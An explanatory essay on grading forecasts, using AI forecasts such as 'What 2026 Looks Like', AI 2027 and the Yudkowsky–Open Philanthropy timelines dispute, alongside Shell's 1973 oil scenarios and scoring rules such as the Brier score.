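The grader should split the scenario into claims before looking up any outcomes. Otherwise an admirer can count one success as five, and a critic can do the same with a failure. The list should show which claims depend on others. For example, if a claim about a hospital depends on a predicted regulatory approval and the regulator refuses, the approval claim is a miss and the hospital claim is void.

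Next, the grader marks the claims that were already true or widely expected when the author wrote the scenario. Such claims make a scenario more believable, but getting them right takes no foresight.

Order, pace and detail need separate grades because an author can be good at one and bad at another. The consultant put the events in the right order, but her pace was too fast. Each ratio in the table is the number of years she allowed divided by the number that passed, such as 6/7 for the program. She got the city wrong, which hardly matters unless she had a particular reason for choosing Oslo.

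The grader also needs a baseline, meaning what a sensible person would have predicted without the story. It could be a survey from the same year, a rival's forecast or a simple continuation of existing trends. If most radiologists in 2012 expected the program in 2019, the consultant did slightly worse than common opinion, but if they expected it in 2035, she did very well, even though her date was early.

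Finally, the published result should include every claim on the list and any major development the scenario left out. For example, a scenario for 2020 written in 2018 could be right in every sentence and still omit the pandemic.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It described AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. He said he wanted to write a detailed future history that was as realistic as he could manage. It is therefore fair to grade the claims as his best guesses, but not to assume he expected all of them to come true.

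*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded the claims for the first three years. Its author called the results impressive and also tried to automate the grading with o3-mini, an OpenAI model.

| Grade | Claims for 2022 | Claims for 2023 | Claims for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Totally incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
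| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The original post gives totals of 8 partly correct and 6 totally incorrect claims, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. Using the corrected totals, 54% of the claims were totally correct and 20% were totally incorrect. The totally correct share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Forecasts usually get less accurate as they reach further ahead, but there were so few claims per year that judging a handful of them differently could change the pattern.

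Some of those judgements are debatable. In the entry for 2024, AI hype begins to fade, and growth in chatbot use has slowed because the people who enjoy chatbots already have them. One reader called this passage "completely on the money", but it makes at least two claims. Usage figures can settle whether growth slowed. Hype has no agreed measure, so a single grade for the whole passage obscures which claim can be checked.

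Astral Codex Ten gave a bolder verdict, "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Those are errors of timing, whereas the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't happen. A grader who counted all three as misses would lose the evidence that he had sometimes been too cautious.

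The verdict also comes from an interested party. Scott Alexander wrote it in the post that launched *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote with Kokotajlo. A little later, in a passage that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast reproduces, he said more carefully that someone who didn't check the date might take the 2021 essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since.

Alexander adds that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year after the essay appeared. Few of the predictions had come due by then, so the job is evidence that people in the field found the essay impressive, but little evidence that it was accurate. The essay had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked for OpenAI. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*. Alexander opened his launch post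 for it with the first essay's record, so the first essay's reputation helped introduce the second. But the graded years end before the developments that make *AI 2027* controversial.

How impressive the record is depends on the baseline. Alexander recalls that AI in 2021 had trouble adding single-digit numbers, so an outsider who assumed little change would have done badly. A reader of *AI 2027* asked a harder question, whether the best-informed people in 2021 would have found the essay a somewhat boring default. Answering it would require forecasts those people wrote down at the time, because hindsight bias could distort their recollections now.

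Kokotajlo has since graded the essay himself, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). An author knows better than anyone what he meant by a vague phrase, but he has a reason to read it generously. His grades are most persuasive when he marks himself wrong, or when an outsider has graded the same claims independently and agrees.

### The first year of *AI 2027*

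In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, mainly to find out how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. It expressed this as a pace ratio, where 1 means events have kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they have moved half as fast. For example, if the scenario has a test score rising from 40% to 80% in a year and the actual score reaches 66%, the score has gained 26 of the predicted 40 points, a pace ratio of 0.65.

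That was also roughly the overall result for the quantitative predictions. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives several averages. The averages across categories range from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging across categories gives a category with one prediction as much weight as a category with ten. The authors thought the individual figures were a worse guide and chose the category averages, which were less flattering to their scenario.

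The choice greatly changes the dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which matches the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84% of the story's pace, the same process would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, and at 58%, from about April 2028 to January 2030.

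A pace ratio also depends on an accurate starting point. *AI 2027* included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project later told a reader that this estimate had been too high, because it was made before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

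A wrong starting figure can greatly change a forecast's grade. Suppose a story has AI making research 20% faster in January and 50% faster in December, a rise of 30 points. If the true figures are 0% and 25%, the real rise is 25 points, or 83% of what the story predicted. A grader who measures from the story's January figure instead gets a rise of only 5 points, or 17%. The 83% compares only the rates of change, while the 17% also penalises the story for its mistake about January. The later figures are uncertain too. The same reader pointed out that users of one model had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

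Averages can also hide successes. When a critic cited a score of 80% for AI companies' revenue, one of the graders replied that the figure combined revenue with company valuations. Revenue alone was ahead of the scenario, and had moved further ahead since the grading.

A ratio for 2025 is weak evidence about the most contentious part of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research. Stretching the whole timetable by a constant factor assumes that the later acceleration will happen as described, only more slowly. But its authors expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would delay events further unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

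A ratio also doesn't measure how a scenario compares with other forecasts. If most forecasters had expected half the progress that occurred, a scenario that predicted too much might still have been closer to the truth. The AI Digest surveyed forecasters about AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. Those forecasts could serve as a baseline for any predictions in *AI 2027* that cover the same measures. The AI Futures Project also collaborated on that analysis, so it isn't an outside assessment of the project's work.

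### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers restricted oil supplies, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell is famous for anticipating this. The business magazine strategy+business writes that scenario planning alerted Shell's managing directors to the crisis in advance. Shell (2013) credits its 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars".

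Much of the story comes from Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team. He told it in *Scenarios* (Wack 1985), twelve years after the shock, but other writers have gone back to the planning documents.

The early documents show little foresight about prices. According to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), a Shell paper of January 1971 included no price above $2.75 a barrel for 1975. Later that year the planners produced four scenarios. One assumed steady growth, and the others explored a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, a weak world economy, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. Wack admits that Shell's top managers could not base any action on these scenarios.

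In September 1972 Wack's team presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when oil companies and producing countries were due to renegotiate prices. The team expected some producers to reach their technical limits by around then. Others, such as Saudi Arabia, would have little reason to pump more oil, because they already earned more than they could usefully spend. The three A scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem.

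The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and Wack says the team designed it to show managers how unlikely this was. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles". Companies would have to find large new reserves in every oil region at once, producers would have to deplete their reserves willingly, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's planners used the conjunction rule to argue against business as usual. The company's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough, so the chance of three independent regions all doing so would be under 3%.

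Wack writes that the A family "emerged as the most likely outcome". By 1973, he says, the team had told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and managers in refining and sales that their business would become a low-growth industry. He adds that the team didn't know when the disruption would come or how high prices would go, "but we knew it would happen". The team also prepared two versions in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years later, so that managers could see what it would cost to prepare too early.

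The documents that Jefferson quotes sound less certain than Wack's account. Jefferson wasn't there when the team wrote them, since he joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974. In a planning book from January 1973, all three A scenarios included sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980. A report from May 1973 examined a single crisis scenario and urged governments to pay attention, but called it "an extreme assumption". That phrase could refer to the severity of the crisis rather than its likelihood, but it still fits poorly with the certainty Wack remembered.

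The name of the most famous scenarios, "the Rapids", is also hard to date. Wack uses it for the scenarios of 1973, but Jefferson says the term first appeared in a planning book of October 1974, a year after the shock. The January 1973 book already contained the disruption, so the team didn't invent the forecast afterwards. But a historian who quoted the 1974 book as evidence of foresight would be quoting people who already knew the outcome.

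| | Shell's scenarios before October 1973 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Supply disruption and sharply higher prices | Both occurred |
| Date | Around 1975, and before 1980 | October 1973 |
| Highest price | $6.15 a barrel, in the January 1973 book | Roughly $10–12 |
| Cause | Producers hold back oil in a tight market | Producers did so, but a war set it off |

Jefferson says he privately suggested $10–12 to Shell's chairman before joining the company. He was recalling this some fifty years later, and without a note from the time, his claim deserves little weight.

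Others besides Shell's planners expected oil to become scarcer. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, reports that a BP study had also predicted that producers would constrain supply, and that President Nixon acknowledged in 1972 that a fuel shortage was coming. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, adds that other oil companies warned governments too. Shell's planners therefore deserve only modest credit for a general warning of scarcer oil. They stood out more for working out why each producer would limit supply, and for building that into the company's planning.

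Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed what Shell did. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method gained its status through the growing business of "thought leadership". Turnbull cites Fosbrook's doubts about the method's effect on Shell's operations, but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Wack says that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 presentations in the months that followed. He says the embargo soon convinced any managers who still doubted the 1973 scenarios.

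Shell's planners sometimes deny that they make predictions. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) says that their method has "never really been about predicting the future", but also that they had to some extent envisioned the oil crises ahead of time. If Shell takes credit for foreseeing the oil crises, it can't excuse its misses by saying they were only scenarios.

The planners can still be credited with a documented warning, at least nine months ahead, of the right kind of event, though its date was about two years too late and its top price little more than half the real one. The billions are harder to credit to the scenarios, because faster reactions after October 1973 may have earned part of the money and Shell's claim counts only the decisions that paid off. According to Jefferson, the early scenario work also encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973.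 Shell sold its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built at a profit.

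## Inferring a view that was never stated as a number

People sometimes grade forecasts that nobody wrote down. A critic infers what an organisation believed from its reports and grants, or what a person believed from a bet and a joke, and then treats that inferred belief as a prediction. Both happened in one online argument in December 2025.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers to refute his account of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He claimed that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the foundation thought AGI was probably at least 30 years away and put the chance that it would ruin humanity at 10% or less. He said much the same of effective altruists, people who try to do the most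 good with their time and money, and particularly of those in Oxford. In his account, these beliefs determined who got funding, and the foundation promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation. He also recalled staff telling him in person that her report represented the views that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant, as did a colleague's report, which put the risk of ruin at about 5%.

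Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if someone showed that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Internal discussion wouldn't count, and neither would a public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He explained in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that he counted only opinions from before ChatGPT, because its release changed which opinions people could hold without losing status. That rule is sensible for the same reason that a forecaster's excuse is more credible if she gave it before the outcome.

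His charge combines a claim about what people believed, a claim about the effects of those beliefs, and a judgment that the effects were bad. Records can help only with the first two. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the effective altruists who replied, noticed "a surprising amount of normative judgment" for a fact check. Another commenter pointed out that neither AGI nor ruin had happened, so nobody could yet call the dates wrong.

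### What Cotra published

Ajeya Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. She said the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the graphs on social media, because the conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In an online question session in early 2021, she described herself as a senior research analyst and still called the report a draft.

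Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, quoted the passage where she converted this into a growth rate. The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise that to 20–30%. At 20%, the economy doubles in just under four years. Cotra was describing the growth the software would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable, so a system could qualify even if laws or cautious customers kept actual growth lower.

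Yudkowsky's summary replaces this milestone with AGI. Scott Alexander made a similar change in *Biological Anchors*, where the foundation asks Cotra when "human-level AI" will arrive. An AI could match people at most tasks years before the economy grew by a fifth in a year. In late 2025, Barnett's median for Cotra's milestone was still around 2045, and he didn't think events had refuted her date.

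The report compared the computation needed to train a transformative system, which falls as programmers find better methods, with the computation that somebody could afford, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra didn't know how much computation training would take, so she used six estimates. A commenter set them out in full in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the LessWrong copy of the argument. With the methods of 2020, the lowest estimate had a median of about 10²⁸ operations and was loosely based on what one brain does in a lifetime. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was meant to cover all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She assumed that each requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, down to a limit.

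Estimates that far apart give a very wide range of dates. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gave her 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and said both were close to her overall view at the time. She wrote this two years later, but the model's 2020 output is consistent with it. One reader took from that output a 17% chance by 2036 and a median of 2053. Those figures are for when somebody could afford to train such a system, which comes before anybody has built one.

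Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in the same 2022 post, more than three months before ChatGPT was released. So "a median 30 years off" describes her view in 2020, but not throughout the period Yudkowsky asked about.

### Whether it was the foundation's view

An organisation can adopt a forecast by publishing it as its own. Open Philanthropy didn't do that with Cotra's forecast, as Cotra herself said. But a leader's endorsement is also some evidence of an organisation's view. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk, explained her report to a general audience in *Forecasting transformative AI* and told readers they could roughly read her chart as the probability of transformative AI by each year.

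In the LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky quoted the probabilities he had given in 2021: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His median was about ten years later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later. But Karnofsky treated his figures as the middle of a wide range of reasonable views, and had also said that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40–50%.

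The foundation's other reports didn't all agree with Cotra's. According to a researcher who had worked at a university centre funded by the foundation, one report published in 2021 implied much later dates, and one published in January 2023 implied much earlier ones. The 2023 report came out two months after Yudkowsky's cut-off, but someone who had worked on it replied that the basic model existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. If so, the foundation was already paying for work that pointed to short timelines but hadn't yet published it.

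Forecasts are harder to infer from grants than from reports. Suppose a foundation thinks transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving within 16 years, and that a grant for safety research will do ten times as much good if AI arrives by then as if it arrives later. The early case then contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value, and the late case contributes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The foundation should design its grants mainly for early arrival, even though it thinks early arrival is unlikely. A critic who inferred the foundation's median forecast from those grants would get a date decades too early.

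Open Philanthropy seems to have reasoned this way. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that his belief in at least a 10% chance within 20 years was important to how much priority the foundation planned to give AI risk. A commenter cited this statement and thought that most of the foundation's AI safety spending was aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky had described. The statement is good evidence against the claim that long timelines controlled the funding, because Karnofsky published it years before anyone had a reason to rewrite the history.

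Yudkowsky answered that when funders tell researchers that AI is probably far off, the resulting papers tend to do net harm. He may be right about what the grants achieved, but that doesn't support his account of why the foundation made them.

The researcher from the university centre accepted the factual part of the charge, and wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the foundation in about 2020, they would be a median of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin, though this "throws away tons of detail". That fairly describes the best-known published views. A database of forecasts should still list them under the people who held them: "Cotra, 2020, about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050; Karnofsky, 2021, at least 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2060; no institutional forecast." An organisation can also publish its disagreements, as Open Philanthropy did for an essay contest in 2023, when it gave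 the judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 as a range from about 10% to about 45%.

### Published, private and remembered evidence

Much of the evidence in the argument came from people's memories, and some came from private records that nobody else had seen.

| Evidence | Kind | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median of about 2050 (2020) | Published | One analyst had long timelines |
| Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 (2021) | Published | So did the person overseeing the work |
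| Karnofsky on a 10% chance within 20 years (2016) | Published | The foundation acted on short timelines too |
| Eight medians from Oxford (2017) | Private record, disclosed in 2025 | Most of that group had short timelines |
| Staff calling Cotra's report representative | Remembered by Yudkowsky | Her view influenced grants |
| Close advisers expecting AI in 10–20 years | Remembered by William MacAskill | Her view was later than many in the foundation's circle |

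In 2017 Toby Ord asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves of their probability of AGI over time. He later looked at the curves again and reported medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these, which was also Ord's own answer, is 2034, only 17 years after the exercise. This is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford, at least for the people in that exercise. Yudkowsky was thinking of MacAskill, who conceded that his own timelines had been wrong but said he shouldn't be taken to represent everyone else there.

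Ord's record also shows a small error in MacAskill's defense of Oxford. MacAskill recalled that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years, which would have been 2032. He was off by two years, perhaps because he rounded, and the error made Ord's view look slightly bolder than it was.

A private record is better than a memory because it has a date and its owner can produce it. Until the owner does, readers have to trust the description. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation said they took short timelines seriously but didn't want this known. Another wished that people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The author publishes only the code, and if she later releases the text, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text existed when she published the code and hasn't changed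 since. Readers would still have to watch for someone who published hashes of ten forecasts with different dates and later revealed only the best one.

### Yudkowsky's own dates

One commenter on LessWrong inferred from a 2017 bet and a 2022 remark that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030. The commenter argued that Cotra's dates therefore hadn't obviously turned out less accurate than his.

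The bet was with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that fears of AI ending the world were fanciful. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still running around on its surface. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay in advance because nobody can collect on a bet after the apocalypse.

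The commenter called this an even-odds bet. Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he should accept only if he thinks the end at least 50% likely. But he also gets to use the money for 13 years. If he can earn a return of r a year above inflation, the lowest probability at which the bet makes financial sense is:

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

With no real return, p is 50%. It falls to 35% at a real return of 2% a year, 17% at 4% and 6% at 5%. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% real interest, except that the borrower doesn't have to repay it if the world ends. Someone willing to borrow at that rate could accept the bet even if they thought the world was perfectly safe.

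Accepting a bet shows at most that a person's probability is above some threshold, and it can't distinguish 51% from 99%. Even that inference assumes the person wanted to make money. With $100 at stake, Yudkowsky may have cared more about the publicity or the fun of it, and the commenter granted that Yudkowsky had said the bet wasn't very serious. Caplan reported that Yudkowsky was impressed by Caplan's perfect record in public bets, which would be a reason not to bet against him if the aim were to make money.

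A bet's terms can also make it weaker evidence of what the bettor believes. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on whether the world economy will change dramatically by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. Karnofsky wins whether the change is good or bad, so the bet doesn't show which he expects.

Yudkowsky made the 2022 remark in a tweet two days after ChatGPT's release. He guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here" and that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A child conceived then would start kindergarten in about September 2028. The commenter took "fair chance" to mean 50%, which makes late 2028 Yudkowsky's median date for AI killing everyone.

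However, people in the Good Judgment poll took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%. If Yudkowsky meant that the child had a 75% chance of reaching kindergarten, and the risk was the same every year, his median would be late 2036. He was also making a dark joke, in which a reassuring forecast turns out to be horrifying, so he may have chosen kindergarten because it sounded bleak rather than because he had calculated a date.

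The commenter accepted that both statements were partly jokes, but didn't want to reward people "for only making joking predictions instead of 100-page reports". Another reader correctly objected that working out what Yudkowsky believed is neither a reward nor a punishment. It may be unfair that a forecaster who publishes a model gives critics more to attack than one who makes jokes, but that doesn't make it any clearer what the jokes claimed.

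### "I don't know, but your timelines are too long"

Yudkowsky objected to anyone reading a date into his words. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. In his view, saying "I don't know" is better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff".

The objection is partly sound, because a person can show that an argument fails without having a better estimate. But someone who tells a forecaster with a median of 2050 that her timeline is predictably "too long" implies that AI will more likely than not arrive before then. Yudkowsky more or less admitted this in his December 2021 critique of Cotra's report, where he wrote that his outward behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

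That sentence is better evidence than the bet or the joke, because he was writing seriously about his own timelines, and before ChatGPT. It still doesn't give a year. A median of 2030 would fit it, and perhaps 2040 would too.

To get from "well before 2050" to 2028–2030, the commenter also relied on what Yudkowsky hadn't said. Yudkowsky had attacked the 2050 estimate at length, but as far as the commenter knew, he had pushed back against very early dates only once, in the kindergarten tweet. Yudkowsky's answer shows why inferring a view from silence is risky. He said he had disliked the title of *AI 2027* because it would damage credibility when 2027 came, but had kept quiet because he didn't expect a complaint to have any effect. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if he had complained. If Yudkowsky remembers his reasons correctly, his silence about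 the title didn't mean he agreed with it.

Silence is better evidence of agreement when the person had a clear reason to speak and an easy way to do it. A chief executive who hears her company's forecast misquoted at her own press conference and lets it pass has probably accepted the misquoted version.

Yudkowsky had repeatedly called people who believed the 2050 estimate fools. The commenter's strongest point was that this would be very unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so Yudkowsky must be confident that it will come sooner. But a person can call an argument foolish and still think its conclusion might be roughly right. The record supports an entry such as "Yudkowsky, December 2021: median apparently well before 2050, by his own account; no year or probability given."

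### The Olympiad figure

During the argument, Yudkowsky gave an example of how a funder's wishes might influence the forecasts it pays for. He wrote that a grant-maker could hire superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and "get back 1% probability on AI IMO gold by 2025". IMO gold is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so 1% would have been an embarrassing forecast.

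A commenter assumed that the figure came from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity and looked it up. On pages 627–628 of the tournament's report, the superforecasters' 5th percentile for an AI winning gold was 2025. A 5th percentile is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 5% chance of happening, so the group had given an AI at least a 5% chance of winning gold by 2025, five times the number Yudkowsky remembered. The commenter asked him for another source, in case he had meant a different forecast.

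Even after the correction, the superforecasters' forecast looks poor, because they still thought gold by 2025 very unlikely. They also did badly on other questions. According to the same discussion, in 2022 they expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025.

If the superforecasters had been telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, they should have predicted faster progress, as its own analyst had. This weakens Yudkowsky's point. He replied that the foundation might secretly have wanted them to be more sceptical than its analyst, but he accepted that they might simply have given an honest but terrible forecast.

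### Comparing forecasts on the same event

Two medians can make forecasters seem further apart than they are. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and another gives it 15%, as Cotra did in 2020. Their medians are 2036 and about 2050, which seem to contradict each other.

If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.50 to 0.15, or about 3.3 to 1. Statisticians often measure this in bits, where each bit is a factor of two:

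log₂(0.50 / 0.15) ≈ 1.7 bits

If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.50 to 0.15, or about 1.7 bits. That is less than the 2 bits of evidence that two heads in a row give for a coin being double-headed rather than fair. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2036, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.85 to 0.50, or about 0.8 bits.

Even a median of 2029 would change this little. A forecaster who in 2020 gave a 50% chance by 2029, and thought the chance was the same every year, would have given about 71% by 2036. Arrival by 2036 would favour that forecast over Cotra's by about 2.2 bits, although the medians are 21 years apart.

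The result also depends on the date, so the checker should choose it in advance. Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance that anyone could afford the training by 2030, so a rival who had said 50% would gain about 2.7 bits over it if the arrival came by then.

Nobody can compare Yudkowsky with Cotra in this way, because he gave no probability for 2036 and never adopted her milestone. He did give one for the Olympiad. According to the discussion, he put gold by 2025 at 16%, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8%. If both meant the same thing by gold, Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit. The tournament's figure for the superforecasters was at least 5%, so he beat them by at most 1.7 bits. He remembered their figure as 1%, which would have made the margin 4 bits.

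## Deciding how much credit a forecaster is due

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability against the outcome. The most common one, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the two, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25. Some tournaments add together the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so a grader should say which version she used. If a forecaster used a word instead of a number, the grader can score each reasonable reading of it and check whether the verdict changes.

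### Several scores for one forecast

Suppose a consultant said in 2015 that some hospital would "likely" let machines read chest X-rays alone by 2025, and none did. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36 if "likely" meant 60%, 0.56 if it meant 75% and 0.81 if it meant 90%. Someone who gave the claim an even chance would have scored 0.25, so the grader can report that she did worse than that on all three readings. But the grader can't say whether she did worse than a colleague who said 70%, because his score of 0.49 is better than hers if she meant 75% or 90% and worse if she meant 60%.

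Now suppose that a hospital made the change in March 2025.

| | "Likely" means 60% | "Likely" means 75% | "Likely" means 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By 2025" means before the year began | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| "By 2025" means before the year ended | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

She scored worse than an even-chance forecast on every reading in the first row and better on every reading in the second. The grader should publish both rows and leave the verdict open, because averaging the six scores would hide the difference between them.

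A single score also depends heavily on luck. A forecaster whose 75% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still score 0.56 on a quarter of them. Suppose the consultant called 20 events "likely" and 12 of them happened. Her average score is 0.24 if she meant 60%, 0.26 if she meant 75% and 0.33 if she meant 90%. The 60% reading matches her success rate, so an admirer who chose the reading after counting the successes could make her look perfectly calibrated. The grader therefore has to settle on the readings before counting the successes.

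### Forecasts that nobody remembers

During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus called Paul picked the right result eight times out of eight by choosing between boxes of food. As Gardner points out in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, the odds of calling eight coin tosses correctly are one in 256, but thousands of pundits were making predictions too. If 1,000 pundits had each picked eight results by tossing a coin, about four would have had perfect records, and the chance of at least one perfect record would have been 98%.

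A forecaster who makes many predictions is likely to get some right by luck. If each of a commentator's bold predictions has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, making 50 of them gives her a 92% chance of at least one success. That success is weak evidence of skill until someone counts her other predictions. A grader can get a fairer sample by taking every prediction in a book or a year of newspaper columns than by searching for predictions that came true.

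People also select failed forecasts this way. In a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell (2013), who studies how people judge success, gives the example of those who thought Elvis or the Beatles would fail. They were probably being sensible given what they knew, but their remarks became famous because the musicians succeeded. People still remember Ballmer's remark about the iPhone for a similar reason, and nobody collects any correct dismissals he may have made of phones that flopped.

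How a forecast is judged can have serious consequences for the forecaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their assessment of the risk before the deadly earthquake at L'Aquila. Italy's highest court cleared the scientists in 2015. Judging seismologists only on the weeks when earthquakes struck would give the best record to someone who predicted an earthquake every week, because false alarms would not count.

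### Bold forecasts that come true

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to recent information predict extremes more often, so they get more of them right.

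Suppose inflation differs from its usual level by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two forecasters see the same clue, which equals that amount plus a random error with the same standard deviation. Because half of the variation in the clue is error, the best forecast of the difference is half the clue's value. The careful forecaster predicts that half, while the excitable one predicts the full value.

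| | Careful | Excitable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of very high inflation (over 2 points above usual) correctly called | 6% | 64% |
| Share of calls of very high inflation that come true | 60% | 18% |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.71 points | 1 point |

The excitable forecaster catches about ten times as many of the extremes, but her typical error is as large as if she had ignored the clue and forecast the usual level every time. She would nearly always win a magazine's prize for predicting high inflation.

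Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts that economists had given the Wall Street Journal. According to *That guy who called the big one?*, a press account of the study, the data covered roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. The correlation between correctly calling extremes and average error was 0.53, so economists who correctly called more extremes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist who correctly called the most, six, had an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others.

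Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few who correctly expected high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. In the previous two periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Three years of data on one group of economists is not much, and the 41.5% figure describes a single person. Some of the correlation is also built in, because someone who makes more extreme forecasts will usually have both more extreme successes and more large errors. The study shows that these economists' successes came with misses elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they had no insight.

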